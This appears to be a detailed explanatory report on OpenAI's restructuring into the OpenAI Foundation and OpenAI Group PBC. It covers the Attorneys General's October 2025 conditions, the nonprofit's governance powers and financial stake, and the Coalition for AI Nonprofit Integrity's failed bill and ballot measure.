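# The outcome of OpenAI's restructuring and the response of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

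## What did OpenAI plan to change, and why did it keep the nonprofit in control?

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and in December 2024 proposed a structure that would let the business run itself. Two state Attorneys General investigated the plan, and former employees, charities and a rival billionaire opposed it. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control but kept most of the rest. On 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

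### The charity and its capped-profit subsidiary

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicated its property to its charitable purpose and barred any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. A group of California foundations and nonprofits later quoted those clauses against the company in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature of OpenAI's Assets* (2025). The original purpose was to fund AI research and, "when applicable", to release the technology as open source. In 2020 the nonprofit replaced the open-source language with what all sides now call the mission: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as a highly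 autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI (2024) reported in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it had raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. OpenAI (2025) alleged in its court counterclaims against Musk that he had pledged $1 billion. By 2019, OpenAI's leadership estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, mostly for computing power and staff, and it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

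The nonprofit wholly owned a manager company with the power to govern the subsidiary, whose operating agreement placed the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Profits were also capped, so first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The petitioners thought a hundredfold return so unlikely that the cap might never take effect. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and about $13 billion in all.

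Altman praised this arrangement to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Six months later, the nonprofit's board used its power to fire him. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and he soon returned as chief executive. Investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after that, according to Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the company in the newsletter Obsolete.

### Why two Attorneys General had a say

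In the United States, state attorneys general are responsible for suing a charity's directors if they neglect its purpose, since a charity has no shareholders to do so. Two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters and assets.

California's claim is a little harder to establish, since courts normally leave a corporation's internal affairs to the state that chartered it. The petitioners conceded that Delaware law governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings. But they argued that the rule does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction, and OpenAI had built up its charitable assets while based in California. California law also covers any out-of-state charity that does business or holds property in the state,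 and it lets the Attorney General demand documents and sworn testimony.

Complaints had reached both offices well before OpenAI published its plan. CalMatters (2025) reported that the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to them repeatedly after Altman's firing to urge an investigation. On 6 December 2024, one of Bonta's deputies asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. Jennings disclosed her own investigation in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

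### The December 2024 proposal

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with ordinary stock and a stated public benefit in its charter. A Delaware PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit, which here would be OpenAI's mission. Delaware created the form in 2013. Anthropic and Musk's company xAI had both adopted it (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*).

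Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its stake in the subsidiary for PBC shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI planned the change mainly to raise money. It wrote that investors wanted to back the company but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It added that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Investors had also set deadlines. The petitioners cited press reports that the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive the full $40 billion from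 a later round led by the Japanese group SoftBank. These deadlines are better evidence of why OpenAI was in a hurry than of where the plan came from, since Reuters had reported the plan in September 2024, before the SoftBank round. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises to Serve Public Good* therefore gets the order wrong when it says that OpenAI launched the conversion to collect SoftBank's money.

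Most readers took the December post to mean that the nonprofit would lose control of the company. The post never said so outright, and OpenAI's lawyers later denied it, but a charity that only holds shares and makes grants does not govern a company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also says the initial proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business.

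### Who objected, and what they wanted

The opponents had different aims, and some of their demands pulled in opposite directions.

Musk had left OpenAI after losing a struggle for its leadership in 2018, and now owned a competitor. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and the company of betraying the founding principles he had given money to support, and asked the court to block the restructuring. In February 2025 he led an investor group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but Altman rejected the offer. California's attorney general declined to join the lawsuit, according to a wire report carried by Fidelity (*California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Shortly before the May reversal, a federal judge dismissed some of Musk's claims and let others proceed toward a trial in 2026.

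On 9 April 2025, more than 50 California foundations, labor groups and nonprofits, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets, and move those assets to nonprofits wholly independent of OpenAI. They wanted the valuation to include the nonprofit's right to direct the company and to treat Musk's bid as a minimum. The San Francisco Foundation and the advocacy group LatinoProsperity led the group. The petition was a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

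The coalition's model was the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in California into for-profit companies in the 1990s, when regulators made the insurers endow independent foundations. Blue Cross of California alone gave more than $3 billion in stock to two of them. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED. The coalition was concerned about where the assets would end up.

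Not For Private Gain, a separate group of former OpenAI staff, lawyers and academics that included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, wrote to both Attorneys General on 17 April, asking them to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that no price could make up for the loss of control, because no sum of money could buy the nonprofit comparable influence over AGI again. The letter compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. In response to OpenAI's argument about capital, it said that investors had complained about the unfamiliar profit caps, and that OpenAI had never explained why a simpler share structure required an end to nonprofit control. This was a good point, and OpenAI's next move supported it.

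The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), another separate group, backed AB 501, a California bill that would have blocked the change.

### The reversal of 5 May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in OpenAI (2025), *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, that OpenAI made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the two Attorneys General. Altman gave employees the same explanation. He apparently told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had played no part, a claim that Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, openly disbelieved. How much each opponent contributed is harder to judge than the announcement suggests, because OpenAI was waiting on both Attorneys General and had good reason to thank them.

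OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the business from the nonprofit, but it kept the PBC and confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Altman argued that caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. All shareholders, including the nonprofit, would now hold ordinary stock. Taylor would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be, but he said that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors and that the two boards would probably have the same members at first.

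Altman told reporters that the new plan was "well over the bar" for fundraising and that he still expected SoftBank's investment. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from the investor's side. Obsolete cited the remark as a sign of how little OpenAI had conceded, but it could also mean that SoftBank had never objected to nonprofit control. Microsoft, the largest investor in the for-profit, was still negotiating.

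The petitioners were not satisfied. In a statement reproduced in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, Blackwell called for OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent public trust, which followed from the petitioners' April request. A nonprofit that keeps control of OpenAI and shares board members with it is further from an independent foundation than the nonprofit in the December plan would have been.

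### Could the nonprofit's control be empty?

Not For Private Gain had asked for the nonprofit to stay in control, and OpenAI's announcement nominally granted this. The group's follow-up letter, dated 12 May by The Star's *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (2025), called the announcement a possible step in the right direction but criticized it thoroughly. OpenAI had published few details, so Not For Private Gain (2025) worked out what Delaware law would provide by default and compared six safeguards under the old structure and the two plans.

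| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the Attorneys General can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumored no | No |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
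| AGI, once developed, belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The letter focused on the top two rows. Under the 2019 structure, the subsidiary's managers had a contractual duty to put the mission first. A PBC's directors have a duty to balance the mission against other interests, whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit fired directors for choosing profit over safety, their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. Voting control is also weaker than management. A controlling stockholder can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and approve or reject fundamental transactions, but it does not run the company the way the nonprofit could through its manager company.

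Enforcement would also weaken, because the Attorneys General supervise the charity's board and could not make it use powers it no longer had. Inside the PBC, only significant stockholders could sue over neglect of the public benefit, and the group knew of no reported case in which any had done so in the more than ten years the Delaware statute had existed.

It proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission, with all other interests subordinate. It also proposed that the nonprofit keep at least its existing powers, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, or that an independent body enforce the duty.

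On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), parts of which also bear on the newer objection. They wrote that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. This settled whether the nonprofit could fire directors, which press reports had described as undecided a few days earlier. The nonprofit would also have to consent to significant decisions, including a change to the mission, a sale or any other change of control.

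The lawyers' response to the petition was combative. They wrote that no "conversion" was under way, so the health-insurer precedents did not apply, and that those cases had in any event rested on a statute specific to health facilities. They said the nonprofit's charitable assets consisted mainly of its equity in the subsidiary, which nobody had diverted. They also said that many potential investors had turned down recent rounds because of the unusual structure, and that those who did invest had required near-term changes. The lawyers called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was accurate on 15 May, but the petitioners had been describing the December plan. The lawyers repeatedly brought up Musk and suggested that the petitioners' arguments echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that it had taken no money from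 Musk or any other competitor.

The lawyers conceded the critics' premise that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests", and they offered no clause that would rank the mission first. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC" that the nonprofit still had. The nonprofit's stake and the wording of the PBC's certificate were still unsettled, and either Attorney General could still try to block the plan.

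## What did the October 2025 agreements change?

In late October 2025 both Attorneys General agreed not to oppose the plan, after OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) set out his conditions in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, and Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The two lists of conditions match almost paragraph for paragraph. Not For Private Gain (2026) paired them in a table, and the only commitments without a Delaware counterpart concern California itself, such as keeping both headquarters there.

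The legal strength of each condition depends on where OpenAI wrote it down. Some are in the company's certificate of incorporation, which binds every future board unless the company amends it. Others are in private contracts between the nonprofit and the company, and the rest are promises to the Attorneys General. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. Bonta's agreement not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office.

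### Who chooses the company's directors

The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N stock. While it holds that stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. A single Class N share carries a majority of the votes in director elections, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard study of the certificate (Fried and Reiter, 2026). The nonprofit would therefore still choose every director even if its financial stake shrank to almost nothing.

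Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. The memorandum does not list that step among the events that require notice to Bonta, but it does list a change of control, and giving up the stock would presumably count as one.

The nonprofit's board fired chief executive Sam Altman directly in 2023, but that decision now belongs to the company's directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the directors who are not employees to approve a dismissal. The trade site's article relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk as an expert witness. The nonprofit's board could still replace company directors who refused to dismiss Altman.

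Other stockholders' one power over the board is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The company started with eight directors, so the limit was two a year. Two accounts of this rule, both citing Article V of the certificate, differ on which shares count. Fried and Reiter put the threshold at two-thirds of the votes that the nonprofit does not hold. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts it at two-thirds of all stockholders' votes, including those of the nonprofit, which owned 26% of the company when the deal closed.

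If all shares count, investors who want to remove a director against the nonprofit's vote need 66.7 percentage points out of the 74 that the nonprofit does not own, or about 90% of all other shares. If the nonprofit's stake falls to 20%, they need 66.7 out of 80, or about 83%. Such a fall is plausible because OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and selling new shares would dilute the nonprofit's stake. But if Fried and Reiter are right, the nonprofit's shares are not counted, and the investors need only 67% of the other shares, whatever the nonprofit owns. Their description is the more exact of the two, so the lower threshold probably applies.

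On either reading, investors could not have removed anyone at closing without the support of Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company. Employees and all the other investors together held 47%, and even the lower threshold requires 49.3%.

A successful vote might not achieve much, because the nonprofit would fill the empty seat. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite". Not For Private Gain took it more seriously, since investors could use it against the directors most committed to the mission.

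### The duty to put the mission first

In May, Not For Private Gain had asked for a clause in the certificate that would rank the mission above every other interest. OpenAI accepted such a clause only for safety and security issues. Under Article III, directors who decide such issues "must solely consider the Mission" and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests or anything else. Following that rule cannot count as a breach of their duties. On all other matters, they balance the usual three interests of a PBC.

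Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the memorandum does not fully define. The category includes everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides, along with the company board's own decisions on the same matters. Fried and Reiter expect the category to be broad, because many AI projects raise some question of safety. Not For Private Gain regretted that the category did not explicitly include areas such as lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

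Commentators disagree about how far this departs from the 2019 structure. Fried and Reiter, who write mainly about the risk to investors, find the two structures very similar. Delaware law has no formula for balancing the three interests, so directors could choose to give profit a weight of 20%. A court would uphold any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Even then, directors without a conflict of interest would not have to pay damages. Not For Private Gain, by contrast, called the nonprofit's new powers a significant downgrade from its old management of the business.

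Both assessments are fair because they address different concerns. The company's directors can still put the mission ahead of profit in ordinary business, so an investor who worries that they will do so has gained little protection. But the 2019 operating agreement required this priority, and the directors are now bound by it only on safety and security.

### The power to halt a release

The SSC is the nonprofit's most direct way to intervene in the company's work. It existed before the recapitalization, and OpenAI agreed to keep it as a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

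The committee and the company now come under separate boards, so the two entities had to sign a contract. Under the memorandum, that contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization. OpenAI must send Bonta the contract and any material amendment, and must warn him before materially changing the committee's authority. The public knows that the committee can stop a release. It does not know which decisions the company must bring to the committee, because OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority.

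The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The memorandum does not restrict the committee's other members in this way, so they can serve on both boards.

The nonprofit also needs staff and access to oversee a company of this size. The company must give it, free of charge, the services it reasonably needs for its mission, including research, AI models and employees' time. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

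### What needs the nonprofit's consent

The company needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the mission in its certificate;
- sell material assets or agree to a "deemed liquidation event", typically a merger or sale of the whole company;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for a category called Class B stock;
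- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These powers let the nonprofit block decisions such as a merger, but it cannot set the company's budget or order it to drop a product unless the SSC treats the matter as one of safety or security. The company also does not need the nonprofit's approval to issue shares that carry no vote on directors, so the nonprofit cannot use these powers to protect its percentage of the equity.

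AGI is also missing from the list. Under the old structure, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's license did not cover it. Fortune reported that under a new agreement, announced the same day as the recapitalization, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that reach AGI, and an independent panel of experts will verify that they have reached it. The nonprofit now has the same powers over AGI as over any other model. This was a large concession to commercial investors, and the California memorandum does not reverse it.

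### Two boards with nearly the same members

All of these powers depend on the nonprofit's board sometimes disagreeing with the company's. At closing, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. OpenAI said this was "to avoid fragmented governance", but a veto is useful only if there is some separation between the boards, because a director who has just voted for a product launch at the company is unlikely to vote against it at the nonprofit.

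The agreements modestly address the overlap between the two boards. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on the duties they owe to each organization.

A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, which Delaware law does not require of a PBC. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that might compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides which relationships are compromising. Obsolete considered the independence of four of the original eight directors doubtful: Altman, who is an employee, and Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or stood to gain from its growth. On that count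 the board had no independent majority, though the board itself counted only Altman as not independent. The agreements also require every member of the company's audit, pay and nominating committees to be independent by the same standard.

### The Charter and the Attorneys General

OpenAI also agreed that the company would publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. The Charter includes OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and to assist it instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain.

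The promise to stop and assist is a weaker commitment than the duty on safety and security. OpenAI did not write the Charter into the company's certificate, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise does not legally bind the company without that step. The Attorneys General could still complain that OpenAI had abandoned a condition of their agreement, but a court would then have to decide what a duty to publish and use a set of principles requires. The promise also depends on OpenAI's judgments about a competitor, including whether it shares OpenAI's values.

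Several conditions give the Attorneys General information they previously had to ask for. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter.

The nonprofit must also give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. Bonta can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to block a change.

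The agreements had a mixed effect on public oversight. The charity that the Attorneys General supervise now runs less of the business. But the Attorneys General now have specific promises to enforce and a schedule of meetings, where before they had a general power that they might not use.

### The nonprofit's money

The nonprofit received 26% of the company. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued that stake at about $130 billion and announced that the nonprofit would initially commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the terms. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

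The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. OpenAI says the nonprofit will get shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, and it will get more shares the further the price exceeds that mark. A tenfold rise over that period requires growth of about 16.6% a year. News reports usually described the condition slightly differently, as a tenfold rise in the company's value within 15 years. The company's total value could rise that much without triggering the warrant, because selling new shares adds to the total without necessarily raising the price of each one.

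OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could receive through the warrant. The Information, cited by Obsolete, reported that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a valuation of $5 trillion. Its source was an unnamed person involved in the talks, and outsiders cannot check the figure without the formula. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that rewarding very fast growth might make the nonprofit less willing to delay a model.

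In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Whether this was a good trade depends on numbers that OpenAI has kept private. Let V be everything the business ever pays out to its owners, and C the most that investors could take under their caps. If we leave aside the nonprofit's small ordinary stake, the old arrangement gave it V − C once V passed C. The new one gives it 0.26V, before the warrant and any dilution. The old arrangement pays more when V − C exceeds 0.26V, that is, when V exceeds about 1.35 times C.

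The only public figures for C are guesses. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated it at about $272 billion, which would put the break-even point near $368 billion, well below the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2025. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that he thought the estimate was too low when Levine made it, and OpenAI has raised much more money since. If C were $2 trillion, the break-even point would be about $2.7 trillion.

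Even publishing C would not show whether the nonprofit gained or lost, because the value of the caps depends on how likely OpenAI is to be extremely successful. Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and possibly more than $500 billion, but someone who doubted that OpenAI would earn trillions could reasonably conclude that the nonprofit had gained. Under the new terms, the nonprofit does better if OpenAI becomes moderately successful, and probably much worse if it earns the enormous profits that the caps were meant to share with the public.

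The table below compares the outcome with the 2019 structure and the December 2024 proposal. It draws on the California memorandum and Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | Votes as a minority stockholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can veto six kinds of change |
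| Nonprofit can halt a release | Yes | No | Yes, through the SSC |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the certificate |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Yes, as the company's board judges it |
| Attorneys General's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit's powers, plus reports, meetings and notice |
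| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, then about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

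## How did the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity respond?

Five weeks after the October agreements, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) sponsored a California ballot measure that would have put OpenAI under much stricter rules. It would have created a state board to decide what OpenAI's mission requires and approve its more capable AI systems in advance. In August 2026, the measure failed to qualify for the ballot because the campaign did not submit enough signatures.

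### Who CANI is and who pays for it

CANI is a small advocacy group formed shortly before its first campaign, in the spring of 2025. Its president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner, lives in New York and teaches LSAT preparation, according to Gizmodo.

Most public information about CANI's funding comes from Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025). CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, said it was a "grassroots" organization whose funders included Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor and former presidential candidate, and the family of Suchir Balaji. Balaji, a former OpenAI engineer and whistleblower, died in November 2024. His family believes he was murdered, though police found otherwise.

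Nobody has said publicly how much these funders gave, and Warren's wording leaves open whether there were others. In May 2025 CANI was too new to have disclosed its funding in tax filings. Its membership is also unclear. Warren said the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell supported the group, but they may not be members. A lawyer at the prominent firm Nielsen Merksamer acted as CANI's agent in state filings, and two lawyers at Rutan & Tucker later handled the ballot measure.

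### The bill that became a law about aircraft

CANI first tried to stop the restructuring through the state legislature. Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the Assembly, filed the relevant text of AB 501, which did not mention OpenAI, on 24 March 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), it covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period. The bill would have barred such a nonprofit from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total, or from becoming a business corporation or a PBC. It would therefore have prohibited a restructuring for which the Attorneys General could otherwise negotiate conditions.

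On 3 April Papan replaced the text of AB 501 with provisions on aircraft liens, which are creditors' claims on planes, and said she needed more time to work on the original idea. The organizers of an open letter supporting the bill added a postscript saying they were shocked. By the time OpenAI reversed course in May, the bill had nothing to do with the company.

### OpenAI's suspicions about Musk

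OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was behind CANI. In a letter that Politico reported on 1 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom, asked the group for a meeting and the names of its funders. She wrote that several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" from Musk's campaign against the company. Warren denied that Musk funded the coalition and accused OpenAI of trying to distract people.

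OpenAI then tried to subpoena CANI about its funding and any connection to Musk. In July 2025, OpenAI filed a complaint against CANI with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign finance law. O'Leary alleged "multiple violations" of that law and asked for an immediate investigation, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). It is unclear what the commission did with the complaint.

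*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 article in The Verge, reported that at least seven nonprofits, including CANI, the San Francisco Foundation and the AI policy group Encode, said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI. Besides Musk, O'Leary named Mark Zuckerberg and the Anthropic investors Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar as possible funders of OpenAI's critics, according to Futurism.

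The evidence that OpenAI made public about CANI and Musk was thin. OpenAI noted that Gardner lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The company's owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* repeated their explanation. Balaji's family had asked Musk to investigate his death, which shows contact between a CANI funder and Musk but not that Musk gave money. That CANI and Musk made similar arguments also proves little, because former OpenAI employees and California charities had made many of the same ones.

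O'Leary's question about money was still reasonable, because CANI wanted a law that would mainly affect one company and had named only some of the people paying for the campaign.

### The ballot measure and its rewriting

Before the May reversal, CANI told Politico that it wanted OpenAI's assets to serve nonprofit purposes and that organizations founded to develop human-level AI for humanity "should remain true to that mission". The ballot measure is better evidence of what it thought of the October agreements.

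Poornima Ramarao, Balaji's mother, filed the measure on 1 December 2025. Ballotpedia (2025) credits the filing to her and CANI, but the state's records name only Ramarao as the proponent.

The first version was the more radical one. According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, a new board could have reversed any covered nonprofit's conversion to a for-profit since 1 January 2024, presumably including OpenAI's recapitalization. Three of the board's seven to nine seats would have gone to people who had proposed ways for the regulated organizations to fulfill their missions, or to those people's representatives. Up to two more would have gone to former employees who had shown commitment to an organization's mission, so OpenAI's critics could easily have held a majority.

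On 5 January 2026, Ramarao submitted a new text, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026), which dropped the power to reverse conversions. It would let a court cancel transactions that violated the act, but OpenAI had completed its recapitalization before any such act existed. The new version largely accepted the structure that the Attorneys General had allowed and sought to regulate it. This was a considerable retreat for the coalition, which had first tried to ban the change.

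The new text also expressly defined a conversion to include creating a structure in which a nonprofit retains control over a PBC, so OpenAI could not easily have repeated its legal argument that no conversion had taken place.

### How the measure compared with the October agreements

| | October agreements | Amended ballot measure |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | Meetings, reports and notices to the Attorneys General | A seven-member state board with subpoenas and fines |
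| Legal force of OpenAI's promises to California | A memorandum that Bonta can enforce in court | A statute that private citizens could also enforce |
| Independence of the nonprofit's board | At least two directors who do not sit on the company's board | Three-quarters of directors, under a strict test |
| Safety and security | Not fully defined | Ten categories, including jobs, democracy and the environment |
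| More capable AI | The nonprofit's SSC can halt a release | The state board must approve expansion in advance |
| Giving up control of the company | 21 days' notice to Bonta | A court must approve |
| Financial consequence of a serious breach | No set amount | A fee at least equal to the value of the nonprofit's stake and control |

The measure's biggest change would have been to who interprets the mission. Under the October agreements, OpenAI's directors decide what it means for AGI to benefit humanity. Under the measure, anyone could have proposed an interpretation, and the board would have chosen the best proposal or combined several. If OpenAI's own proposal and another were about equally good, OpenAI's would have won. OpenAI could have objected that a standard was not feasible, but reduced profits alone would not have been sufficient grounds. Adopting a standard would have required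 five of the board's seven votes.

Five elected state officials would have appointed the board, with the Governor and the Attorney General choosing two members each. The officials would have had to give primary consideration to a list of at least 30 candidates maintained by a committee of academics, technology safety specialists and nonprofit lawyers. This board was more conventional than the first version's and had no seats reserved for the critics.

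#### Promises that other people could enforce

The measure would have turned OpenAI's commitments to Bonta into obligations under state law, with penalties of up to $5 million for each violation. Changing them would have required the consent of the Attorney General, the new board and a court. The measure also covered written public statements about using technology for the public benefit, so it could have given the Charter's stop-and-assist promise legal force that it probably lacks now.

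Any California resident, donor, or current or former employee could have sued, as could anyone who would benefit if OpenAI kept its commitments. That last group could include everyone, since OpenAI promises to benefit all of humanity. Plaintiffs would have had to give 60 days' notice, and could not have sued if the state was already pursuing the same violation. A successful plaintiff would have received between 25% and 50% of the penalties. Musk would have qualified as a donor, but so many other people were eligible that his eligibility is little evidence of who was behind the measure.

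Such broad enforcement would have addressed a weakness in the October agreements, which depend on the Attorneys General being willing to act. But it could also have produced many lawsuits over vague promises, and the share of penalties would have encouraged them. The measure called any material breach "charitable fraud," even if no one meant to deceive.

#### A separate board for the nonprofit

The independence rule addressed the overlap between the two boards. A nonprofit director would not count as independent if they had served the company as a director, officer or employee in the past three years, had a material financial relationship with it, or joined the nonprofit's board on a company executive's recommendation. Every nonprofit director at closing except Kolter also sat on the company's board and would have failed the test for that reason alone. Resigning from the company would not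 have made them independent for three years, so the nonprofit would have had to find new people for most of its board.

Other critics had the same complaint. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two organizations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

The drafting was careless in places. One clause allowed a single director to serve on both boards if that person passed the independence test, but anyone on the company's board automatically failed that test. One section gave the nonprofit eighteen months to comply after the first regulations, and another gave it twelve.

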